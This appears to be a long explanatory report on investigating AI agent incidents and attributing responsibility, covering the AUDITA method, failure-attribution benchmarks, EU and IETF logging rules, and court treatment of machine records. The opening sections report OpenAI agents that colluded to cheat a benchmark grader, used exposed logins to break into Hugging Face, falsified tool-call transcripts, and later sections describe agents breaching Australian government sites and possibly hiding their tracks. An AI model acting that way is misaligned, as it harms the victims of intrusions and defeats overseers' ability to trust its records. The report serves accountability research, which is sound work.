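1. Many agents had tasks that were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way.
2. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat, found one another and soon worked out how to compute the secret strings.
3. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would study their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check.
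4. They therefore looked for information about the grader. One agent suggested searching for Hugging Face logins to reach a restricted dataset, another found working logins exposed on the internet, and hundreds joined once someone had found a way in.

Nobody had planted hostile text. The agents were mistaken about how OpenAI would grade them, and messages from other agents turned that mistake into a joint attack. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. (Benchmarks that ask which of several agents caused a failure come up in the next section.)

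The evidence about motives is weaker. The investigators used a model to read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their apparent reasons, often several for each agent. According to its labels, 97 were interested in the grader, 89 were looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts, 25 were acting on a direct assignment or division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. They also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

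The written reasoning is more convincing on whether the agents understood the limits of their task. Agents repeatedly wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Many then took part anyway, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did so.

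### Transcripts that the agents had altered

METR also had reason to be cautious because at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls. The agents had found a way to interfere with the system that runs commands, so a transcript could list one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned different text chosen by the agent. The transcript accurately recorded what the system reported, and a signature on it would have verified.

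Every case METR found was a small experiment and easy to recognise. But its first search for deception missed all the falsified calls, and the later search that found the 96 missed some others. More skilful falsification might leave no trace in a transcript. The message board was useful because agents had announced and shared their methods there. Some agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier parts of their transcripts. METR saw no attempt succeed, but couldn't rule out that some had.

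The agents eventually began signing their messages. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then published public keys, and METR counted 429 signed messages. No outside party vouched for the keys, so a signature showed only that a message came from whoever had first claimed that name. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators identified each message's author by finding the action that wrote it, which also worked for the tens of thousands of unsigned messages.

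### What METR could not establish

Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI, and the model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It also made serious mistakes. One copy reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Another described how an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless title, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a third copy to review that case, it suggested that the second might have made the behaviour sound too serious.

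GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught them. Using a model from another company would be a sensible precaution, although that model could make the same kinds of mistake.

OpenAI had deactivated the main model and locked it away after the incident, so the investigators couldn't run it to test, for instance, whether an agent would still have joined the attack without its peers' messages. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. Nobody could tell the investigators why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early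 on 12 July.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in late July, shortly before this inquiry began, METR called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, including of the agents' motives. The model's deactivation suggests that companies should also keep a secured copy of any dangerous model they take out of use, so that investigators can run it under supervision.

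### The Australian government websites

Investigators outside the company usually have much less evidence. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026), the agents didn't reach individuals' medical records. The Australian government learned of the breach almost three months later.

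The forensics company Asymmetric Security then spent 48 hours examining this and related activity using only public data. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents had got into staging environments, which are test versions of websites, and had probed many other sites between March and September. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the agents targeted 55 sites and that most of the data they collected was public.

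The public traces also suggest how it began. Agents had left messages on a public wiki, and in one preserved message, an agent asks others for Australian prescription statistics and ways to retrieve them. Majid and colleagues infer that the agents started with ordinary research tasks, possibly as part of a test. When they had trouble getting the data, they used outside services to get around the limits on their internet access. This account is plausible, but without the agents' instructions and transcripts, Asymmetric couldn't confirm what anyone had asked them to do.

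Some records were missing or inaccessible, so the company couldn't rule out that the agents had seen sensitive data. It also couldn't determine whether they had hidden their activity on purpose, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026). The agents had opened private accounts on a website analytics service, which concealed their searches, and had created temporary email inboxes, one set to delete itself after 48 hours.

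An agent trying to hide would have good reason to do these things. But an agent might also choose a temporary inbox just because it needed an email address to register somewhere, and the deletion would then happen automatically. A missing page doesn't prove that an agent was hiding either, since someone else may have deleted it. A site administrator deleted the wiki message about prescription statistics.

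Transcripts would help distinguish the two explanations. They might show that an agent had a choice between a lasting inbox and a temporary one, or that it deleted something it had no other reason to delete. They might also contain reasoning about who could be watching, although the absence of such reasoning would prove little.

A network record kept outside the agents' control can at least reveal such activity sooner. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how the institute discovered unauthorised actions by agents in its own tests on 28 July because its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Such a record would have shown OpenAI which sites its agents were contacting, whatever the agents did with their inboxes.

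OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had sometimes tried and failed to erase or change their activity logs in internal tests. This makes deliberate concealment in the Australian case somewhat more plausible. But in the transcript tampering cases METR examined, the agents' written reasoning was always about fooling an automated grader. Nobody has shown that the agents on the Australian sites expected to be graded that way.

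## Dividing responsibility when the guilty party holds a valid key

The hardest case for a signed record is an agent that causes harm and uses its own key to sign an accurate record of everything it does. Every signature verifies, and nobody has stolen a key or altered an entry. People can still disagree about how much responsibility falls on that agent and how much on the agents that gave it information or should have stopped it.

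Zhixu Du and Yiran Chen of Duke University designed *AUDITA* for such disputes. They had robots controlled by language models in mind, but the method also suits payments. Suppose the purchasing firm divides its work among three agents: a reader that reports what invoices contain, a payer that orders payments, and a checker that must block any payment to an account missing from the supplier's file.

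### Messages that cite their reasons

Each message has five parts:

m = (a, π, C, φ, σ)

Here a is the author, π is the content, and C is a list of hashes of the earlier messages the author is acting on. The author commits to bringing about the effect φ, and σ is the author's signature on the other four parts. In the payer's order for 48,000 euros, C would include the hash of the reader's report, and φ would be that the money reaches the account ending 7731.

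The payer signs the citation, and so admits that it sent the order because of the reader's report. A hash chain alone wouldn't show this. AUDITA's message system also rejects commands that cite nothing, and recipients sign a receipt for every message. The recorder publishes a Merkle root at regular intervals, covering the latest messages.

When something goes wrong, the auditor's program sorts the evidence into three groups.

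| Group | What belongs in it | How the program uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | Messages with a valid signature, consistent receipts, certified messages behind every citation, and a place under a published root | Calculates responsibility from these |
| Suspect | Messages that fail any of these checks | Lists them but leaves them out of the calculation |
| Missing | Messages that a citation, receipt or published root refers to, but that nobody can produce | Calculates the result both with and without them |

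### Scoring each agent's part

The investigator first defines the harm as a true-or-false condition, such as "48,000 euros reached an account that isn't in the supplier's file". The program then follows the citations back from the harm and drops any message whose stated effect never happened, such as a payment order the bank rejected.

It looks for the smallest changes to the remaining messages that would have prevented the harm. A set of messages X is a cause if removing all of them prevents the harm, and no smaller part of X would do. The program may hold some other messages, the witness set W, as they really were. Each cause gets the score

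ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where |X| and |W| are the numbers of items in the two sets. An agent receives the highest score of any cause that includes one of its messages.

Suppose a payment needs only one approval, and two agents approve it. The payment stops only if both approvals are removed, so X contains both, W is empty, and each agent scores 1/2. A method that removes one message at a time would give both agents 0. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) discusses a similar problem with two factories that can each dump a pollutant into a river. If neither factory alone could have saved the river's fish, nobody is responsible under a definition based on what each could have prevented.

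The witness set matters when there is a backup. Suppose agent B orders the payment only if agent A doesn't. Removing A's order would trigger B's, and the money would still go out. If the program keeps B from ordering, as in the actual events, removing A's order prevents the payment, so A scores 1/(1 + 1), again 1/2. Du and Chen's robot scenarios contain no such backups, and their witness set is always empty.

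A missing action can also be a cause. In one scenario, a sensor reports that a person has entered a robot's area. The supervisor is required to send a halt within a set time but never does, and the robot continues under an earlier command and injures the person. The program treats the missing halt as an event. Either cancelling the earlier command or sending the halt would have prevented the injury, so the command and the missing halt are each a cause by themselves, with a score of 1. The purchasing firm's checker would also score 1 if it failed to block the payment.

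These scores are not shares of blame, and they don't have to add up to 1. If a dispatcher had passed both approvals to the bank in one message, removing that message would have stopped the payment, so the dispatcher would score 1, twice as much as either approver. A manager who looked only at the scores would wrongly blame the dispatcher, so the program marks an agent as a conduit if it only relayed what it received.

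### Involvement and culpability

Du and Chen therefore separate involvement from culpability. An agent is involved if it was a cause of the harm, and culpable if it also breached one of its duties. They took this structure from the law of negligence, whose elements are duty, breach, causation and harm.

| | The agent breached a duty | The agent kept its duties |
|---|---|---|
| It was a cause | Culpable | Involved but not culpable |
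| It was not a cause | Cited for the breach, cleared of the harm | Cleared |

In the case of the missing halt, the supervisor is culpable and the agent that sent the earlier command is only involved.

A program must be able to check whether an agent met each duty, using only the agent's own certified messages and the certified inputs it had. Another agent's accusation doesn't count as evidence. A program can check "Pay only accounts in the supplier's file" if the file is among the certified inputs, but it can't check "Never make a mistake" without knowing the right answer.

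### Four guarantees and their limits

Entries forged without the agent's key can't change the verdict. They won't have a valid signature, so they go into the suspect group, and the calculation uses only certified messages.

**Deleting evidence creates uncertainty but can't clear the culprit.** Suppose someone deletes the second of the two approvals. The published root still covers it, and the sealed list of messages shows who wrote it, so the program can identify what is missing. If the approval existed, each agent scores 1/2. If it didn't, the first agent scores 1 and the second 0. The program therefore reports a range of 1/2 to 1 for the first agent and 0 to 1/2 for the second, and states whose message is missing. The top of a culprit's range can't fall below its score on the full record.

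Deletion can still help the second agent, because an investigator who needs certainty can rely only on the bottom of that agent's range, which is now 0. The guarantee also covers only messages under a root that the recorder has already published, so someone who controls the recorder can drop a message before publishing the root.

**An insider can make an innocent agent a real cause of the harm, but can't make it culpable.** Suppose the payer's owner has programmed it to send the money to account 7731 and cite the reader's report if that report arrives, and to behave properly otherwise. The reader correctly reports the supplier's real account, and the payer steals the money. Without the report there would have been no theft, so the reader's involvement is 1, and rerunning the incident confirms it. Every signature is valid. But the reader did what its duties required, and nothing the payer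 writes can change that.

Du and Chen acknowledge that this guarantee holds by construction, since they define culpability as requiring a breach by the accused agent itself. The definition needs that requirement because a purely causal method would blame the reader in this attack. Better record-keeping wouldn't prevent this, because the record is already accurate.

A subtler attack gives the attacker no part in the harm. In a simulated factory, one agent breaks its speed limit while the victim sends a vehicle through a corridor, as its duties allow. The attacker's normal plan would have sent a second vehicle the same way and made a collision certain, but the attacker departs from that plan.

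| Victim's route | Attacker | Collision? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | Departs from its plan | Yes, this is what happened |
| Not sent | Departs from its plan | No |
| Sent | Follows its plan | Yes |
| Not sent | Follows its plan | Yes |

The first two rows show that the victim is a cause, because the collision now depends on its route. The attacker isn't a cause, because a collision would also have happened if it had followed the plan. But the attacker made the victim's choice matter. AUDITA can prove this by rerunning the incident with the attacker's normal conduct. If the victim's involvement drops, the program issues a certificate giving the attacker's departure from normal conduct as the reason, with a score from the same formula. Someone must already have defined the attacker's normal conduct for this to work.

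No rule that uses only the record can catch every harmful mistake without also condemning honest ones. Suppose the agent reading a document follows its whole procedure but misreads a smudged 8 as a 3, and the money goes astray. A rule that catches every harmful mistake must condemn this agent, even though it followed its duties.

Writing more detailed duties doesn't solve the problem. Du and Chen show that a rule able to separate right from wrong outputs in every such record could be used to do the agent's job. Anyone could put a candidate answer into a record and use the rule to check it. To catch every misread digit, an auditor must be able to read the invoices correctly. AUDITA instead lets honest mistakes go unpunished, as negligence law often does.

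### Attacks and simulated accidents

Du and Chen tested these guarantees in a simulated factory. They measured error as the distance between the reported responsibility scores and the true ones, so 0 is perfect.

| Test | AUDITA's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Forged messages, 450 trials | Error 0 | The same record without signatures gave errors of up to 0.365 and framed an innocent agent in all 450 trials |
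| Deleted messages, 450 trials | Error at most 0.122, with every deletion flagged | None |
| Insiders framing an innocent agent, 600 trials | Victim's involvement 1.0, culpability 0 | None |
| Accidents that were nobody's fault, 300 trials | Blamed nobody | Language-model judges blamed someone every time |

Another experiment tested whether the certificate could be used against an innocent agent. A supervisor stopped a vehicle for a good reason, and the delay happened to help the attacker frame someone else. AUDITA convicted the supervisor in none of 330 trials and identified the attacker in all of them.

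These results mainly show that the software matches the proofs, because Du and Chen derived the attacks from their own theorems. They computed the true scores with separate code but used the same theory of responsibility, so an error of 0 is not evidence that the theory is right.

The comparison with language-model judges is still informative. In the accidents without a culprit, the judges could answer "NONE" but never did. In another 74 incidents, a moving machine struck a maintenance worker because no agent had sent the required halt. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs unless the list of suspects included the agent that had failed to send the halt. Two further scenarios had identical transcripts, but in one of them a lock had stopped the second command from taking effect. No judge reading only the transcript could distinguish them, but AUDITA could because it also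 had a record of what the machines did.

### A test on real model errors

Du and Chen also ran a team of language-model agents on school mathematics problems. A planner set the task, three solvers worked on it, an aggregator combined their answers by a fixed rule, and a verifier checked the result. Three sets of 480 cases with deliberately introduced faults produced 145 failures to analyse.

| Method | Error |
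|---|---|
| Language-model judge naming one culprit | 0.589 |
| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 |
| AUDITA without its duty check | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| AUDITA with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| AUDITA without the correct answers | 0.159 |

The Shapley value, from game theory, is an agent's average effect on the outcome over all the orders in which the agents could join the group.

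The gap between 0.159 and 0.589 partly reflects how Du and Chen defined the right answer. In 138 of the 145 failures, they held a solver and the aggregator jointly responsible, because the aggregator would have prevented the failure by doing its duty. A judge that must name one culprit can't get such a case fully right. If the aggregator had no such duty, many of those cases would have had a single culprit. Du and Chen also didn't hold agents responsible for honest mistakes, which is why AUDITA did slightly better when it couldn't see the correct answers.

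Shapley values are a fairer comparison because they can also spread responsibility over several agents. AUDITA's advantage over them was modest, and on the smallest model tested, Shapley values were more accurate, with an error of 0.041 against AUDITA's 0.111.

### Judges that only read the transcript

Most research on this problem uses ordinary transcripts, without signatures or any way to rerun the incident. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When, which has 184 failed runs. A judge must name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The best methods in that paper identified the agent in 53.5% of runs and the step in 14.2%.

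AUDITA's main machinery doesn't work on these transcripts. A reduced version that only reads the text identified the right agent in 40.8% of runs, while the same model scored 41.3% to 51.1% in three ordinary judge formats. The reduced version found the right step in 32.1% of runs, within the judges' range of 25.5% to 33.7%. Du and Chen call the results comparable, although the reduced version was worse than all three judges at identifying agents.

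Newer methods do considerably better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map how each step used earlier ones and then trace suspicious steps forwards and backwards. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first picks out unusual steps and shows the judge only those and their neighbours. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and follows the handoffs between agents backwards.

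| Benchmark | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When | Cascade Failure Attribution, combined with an earlier method | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Who&When | CoLFA, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA | CoLFA | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The underlying models differ, so small gaps between methods may mean little. The length of the run matters much more. Runs in LongRCA average 156 steps, and the best of the nine methods that Luo, Ling and Fang compared found the exact step in fewer than one in four runs. They gave the judge the correct answer to the task on Who&When but not on LongRCA, which explains some of the drop in accuracy between the two. In an investigation, naming the wrong step can send engineers to repair the wrong component, so these judges are better at suggesting where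 to look than at settling a dispute.

The high scores on Who&When Pro should be read with some caution. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the 12,326 runs that failed because of the error. This gives the labels a firm causal basis, but inserting errors can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined two of the benchmark's agent systems and found that a simple classifier could detect 95% to 100% of the inserted errors by reading the reasoning in one step at a time, without seeing the rest of the run.

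In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, then lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Untrained judges lost at most 9 points. DeFA uses general models without such training, so its result probably depends less on where the reasoning stops.

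The benchmarks also mostly attribute each failure to one culprit. Du and Chen report that in 58.7% of Who&When runs, a verifier or coordinator stayed silent during the decisive mistake, and the label assigns the blame to another agent. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a benchmark in which one failure can be attributed to several steps.

### Testing a cause by rerunning the incident

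A judge that reads a transcript can only guess what would have happened if something had gone differently. Counterfactual replay tests this by changing one thing and running the rest again. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step with several corrected versions and reruns everything after it. The step counts as a cause if at least one replacement turns failure into success. When the later steps can't be rerun, a model predicts them, which reintroduces some guesswork. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the model that produced the original step generate it again, and measures how the range of outcomes shifts.

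All this assumes that the replay starts from the same situation as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested that assumption with a fixed program in place of a model. They saved 24 intermediate states from runs in which tools sometimes failed at random, restored each one, and compared what followed with the original run. Although the restored states had the same hashes as the originals, 9 of the 24 runs diverged when the tool failure rate was 5%, and 20 diverged when it was 20%.

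The saved state left out the current position in the stream of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every replay matched the original run. Even before that, five copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, so an investigator who only compared replays would have missed the problem. The differences never changed the final result in these tests, but they could matter more when a model reacts to a failed tool.

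AUDITA rightly compares the incident with and without the suspected cause. It first reruns the incident unchanged and stops if the result differs from the record. It then removes the suspected cause and reports that cause only if the harm becomes less likely by at least a set margin δ.

With a hosted model, the program has to rely on repeated trials. To keep the chance of a false report below α, with n reruns of each version, the observed drop must be at least

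δ + 2√(ln(4/α) / 2n)

For α = 5%, the second term is about 30 percentage points with 100 reruns and about 9 with 1,000. A cause that made the theft only slightly more likely would go unreported, which protects the accused agent but may leave the firm without an explanation.

### Where the assumptions fail

Du and Chen assume that nobody steals a key. If someone does, the thief can sign a breach in an innocent agent's name, and the guarantee against wrongful conviction no longer holds.

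They also assume that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. When they moved 31% of the coordination off the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, though in 1,200 trials no agent received more than its true score. An agent that told the payer off the record to steal would escape blame, while the payer would still be held responsible for its own breach. This worry is realistic because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had their own message board.

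Citations are also a weak point, because the message system can require the payer to cite something but can't verify that it cited its real reason. In the simulated bank that Yun and colleagues studied, agents sometimes left out the input that had carried the hostile text. If the payer does the same, the graph won't show the path from the true source to the harm, and the calculation may leave that source out. A record of every input the payer received would let an investigator look beyond its citations.

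The calculation also becomes slow, because each additional candidate message roughly doubles the time, from about 1 second for 8 candidates to 62 seconds for 14. At that rate, 24 candidates would take about 18 hours. The calculation would be impractical for an incident with hundreds of agents unless most of their messages had no path to the harm.

All the evidence comes from mathematics problems and simulated factories. Du and Chen based their scenarios on 42 public records of robot accidents, but none of those accidents had two causes that were each enough to produce the harm alone. They included such cases because legal scholars have long debated them. Nobody has yet tested the system on physical robots or a company's working agents, and it doesn't cover harm that builds up gradually without a clear moment when it occurs.

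### Who writes the duties?

The verdict depends heavily on the duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

Suppose a purchasing firm receives a forged invoice that lists account 7731, and the payer sends the money there. The payer is culpable if its duty was to pay only accounts in the supplier's file, but involved without being culpable if its duty was to pay the account on the invoice. The messages, signatures and scores are the same in both cases, so they cannot by themselves establish whether the payer is culpable.

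A critic could object that AUDITA only moves the dispute from who caused the harm to what each agent should have done. Du and Chen reply that every verdict depends on some standard, and that theirs should always include it. A judge that names a culprit also relies on a standard for each agent's conduct, but doesn't have to state it. They add that the verdict is meant to inform insurers, regulators and courts, and that it doesn't divide legal liability.

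The reply has merit, because an open disagreement about a written duty is easier to resolve than a hidden one, and the causal findings remain useful to people who disagree about the duty. But the guarantee that no insider can make an innocent agent culpable holds only if the insider can't write the duties. A firm could give a supplier's agent a response deadline it can't meet, then blame the agent for the breach whenever a late answer contributes to a loss. The parties should therefore agree on the list of duties before the agents start work, and an outsider should hold a hash of it.

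Agreement on a standard may be hard to reach because people disagree even about whose conduct it should cover. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" that applies mainly to the developer, who is judged on whether they built in specific features, such as showing the user how confident the agent is and where its information came from. Under this standard, the payer's developer could be at fault for a screen that showed the manager only "Invoice ready to pay", even if the payer had fulfilled every duty on the firm's list.

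## What rules require and how courts weigh machine records

The agents' owners can agree on duties among themselves, but the law also imposes some, including record-keeping. If the purchasing firm and its supplier go to court over the 48,000 euros, the judge may have to decide whether to admit the agent's log and what to infer from any gap in it.

### The EU's logging duty

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and those that the provider and the system's users need for monitoring. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must give the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match,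 and the people who verified the result.

The article doesn't mention signatures, hash chains or a separate recorder. An unsigned log that the harness writes about itself could satisfy its wording.

The duty does not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duty was due to start. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duty will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety law (Annex I). Sharif's August draft still gives the old start date of August 2026. It also says, incorrectly, that Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognised standards.

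The purchasing agent probably falls outside the duty because paying suppliers isn't an Annex III use. An agent that screened job applicants would be covered.

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum would have been long enough for the Medicare breach, which the Australian government learned of after almost three months, but far too short for the Microsoft key theft, in which intruders used a seven-year-old key.

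Some researchers read Article 12 as requiring more than companies usually log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. That is a sensible reading of Article 12's purpose, but its text doesn't list records of those responsibilities.

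### Standards still in draft

Two standards are meant to supply the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, will set out common requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems (StandICT.eu, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*). The European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the European standards link the international work to the AI Act, and that a company that follows them is presumed to comply.

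Neither the international standard nor the European one was finished by late September 2026. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* lists the international standard as a final draft and the European one as under approval. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* forecasts that the European standard will be published on 30 May 2027, about six months before the Annex III duty begins. A list of the European draft's topics from VDE, a German engineering association, includes monitoring after sale and using risk management to choose which events to log, but not signatures or a second writer.

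Companies should be wary of products that already advertise compliance with these standards. Sharif's draft claims to support both, but describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes and prEN 18229-1 as one on transparency.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two drafts in the summer of 2026. The July draft, AI 300-1, offers templates for documenting datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it defines no field for the approval step that is supposed to stop a bad payment. Yue Zhao, an author of *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, has asked NIST to cover whatever decides whether a model's proposed action takes effect. The August draft, AI 200-2, covers evaluating AI systems. Neither draft specifies who should write an agent's log.

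### What the IETF drafts ask for

The July text of Kasselman and colleagues' identity draft, since renamed AI Identity Management System, requires durable, tamper-evident logs of authorisation decisions but doesn't specify who must write or sign them. It leaves the retention period and the test for compliance to each deployment.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts an IETF design to AI agents. The design, Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), registers signed statements with an independent service. In this version, the firm that operates the agent signs one record for every "material action", which includes any payment. An independent custodian checks the record's place in a hash chain, stores it and returns a signed receipt. An auditor can then verify the record without the firm's cooperation.

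Emirdag's draft numbers the records so that omissions can be detected as gaps. This works if a record disappears after it is numbered. If the recording software never reports the payment, the next action takes the next number and there is no gap. The draft also lets the custodian number records on arrival, in which case an unreported payment can't leave a gap. Keeping the signing key in separate hardware doesn't help, because the hardware never receives a request to sign the missing record.

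The draft explicitly excludes prompt injection and other compromises of the model. It assumes that nobody has stolen the firm's key, and states that the firm and the custodian could falsify records together. It mainly makes records harder to alter later. The April version was an individual submission set to expire on 15 October 2026.

Sharif's draft handles omissions differently. For high-risk systems, the recorder must write one entry before any action that moves money and another afterwards. If the second is missing, an auditor at least knows that the action was about to happen. But if the recorder skips both, the auditor sees no sign of the action. Sharif also lets a firm replace an entry with a "tombstone" when someone exercises their legal right to have personal data erased. The tombstone shows that an entry existed, but an auditor has to take the firm's word for why it was removed.

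Other drafts each cover one part of the problem. Munoz (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records*, ties the decision to allow an action to the exact bytes of the request, so an auditor could detect that a different request was sent. That draft expires in January 2027. Morrow, in *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems*, points out that proving a system trustworthy doesn't prove that it did what it claims, and proposes receipts for outcomes.

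| Rule or draft | Who writes the record? | Who signs it? | Would a missing entry show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | The high-risk system, automatically | Nobody has to | Not from the log alone |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified | Not from the log alone |
| Sharif | The agent, or preferably a separate recorder at higher trust levels | Optional | Only if its partner entry exists |
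| Emirdag | The operator's recording software | The operator, with a receipt from the custodian | Only if it already had a number |

A firm could follow any of these and still not know whether the agent was faulty or the record falsified. To find out, it would need the independent records described earlier, such as the bank's statement and the provider's copy of the model's output.

### Getting a log into a US court

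American courts already deal with AI records. Xing and colleagues cite *United States v. Rinderknecht*, where an affidavit cited the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of intent. They also cite two civil cases, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, where plaintiffs submitted chatbot conversations as evidence of a defective product. The authenticity of such records depended on sources such as seized devices, admissions and trust in the platform's logs, with no cryptographic guarantee.

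In federal court, a party offering a record must show that it is what the party claims. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. One way to meet this standard is to describe the system that made the record and show that the system produces accurate results.

Since December 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person has been able to replace a live witness on this point. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which experts usually authenticate by comparing hashes. The purchasing firm's technician could certify that the log in court is identical to the one on the server, even if both contain false entries. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process and requires more, because the certificate must show that the process produces an accurate result. An engineer who knew that the recorder sometimes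 dropped tool calls, as SWE-agent's did, could hardly sign that certificate without disclosing the problem.

According to the notes to Rule 902(13), a certificate establishes only authenticity. In their example, even if a web page with a defamatory statement is genuine, the defendant can still argue that somebody else put the statement there. The firm could likewise accept that its log is genuine and argue that a thief signed the order.

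The rule against hearsay, which excludes many statements made outside court, offers little protection against a false log because it applies to statements by people. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that a location marker generated automatically by Google Earth wasn't hearsay. By the same reasoning, the rule might not cover an agent's report that it "checked the account number", even though such reports are often false.

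Proposed Rule 707 would close part of this gap. It covers machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same evidence from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The judge could admit such evidence only if it met the reliability standard for experts. The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments. The judiciary's rules committee published it in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. On the usual timetable, it couldn't take effect before December 2027.

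The rule would probably matter more for interpretations of the log than for the log itself. An entry recording that a payment tool ran at 10:02 looks like an ordinary business record, whereas a language model's conclusion that hidden text in an invoice caused the payment looks much more like an expert opinion. Models in the experiments often made claims that their evidence didn't support, so a reliability check on such conclusions seems justified.

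### The English presumption that computers work

English courts have traditionally presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. A 1984 law required prosecutors to prove that it was. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 on the Law Commission's recommendation, and the common-law presumption applied instead.

The presumption that a computer was working properly saves time when nobody seriously doubts the machine. But a defendant who does needs evidence of a fault, and the error reports usually belong to whoever runs the system. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reforming the presumption in criminal cases in England. It suggested leaving routine material, such as text messages and breathalyser readings, out of any new rule. The law may have changed since then.

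### The Post Office Horizon case

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu built for the Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran the branch. British courts convicted more than 900 people, mostly of theft or false accounting, in cases involving Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

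Lee Castleton's case shows how the burden of proof worked against subpostmasters. Horizon showed a shortfall of almost £26,000 at his branch in Bridlington, and the Post Office sued him. In 2007 the High Court held that Castleton had to prove the branch accounts wrong because he had signed them. He had no lawyer and no access to Fujitsu's error records. He lost and had to pay £321,000 in costs on top of the shortfall.

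About 550 subpostmasters later sued together in *Bates v Post Office*. In the Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times and that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust". Fujitsu's staff could also insert, edit or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Some of the transactions they inserted looked as if the subpostmaster had made them, much as an entry signed with a stolen key looks like the agent's own. The Post Office had publicly denied for years that such changes were possible.

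Fujitsu told courts in its standard witness statements that checksums sealed the files in its audit archive and that staff checked for gaps in the message numbers. These checks protected files only once they were in the archive, so they would not have caught a false entry that a bug had caused or an engineer had inserted before that.

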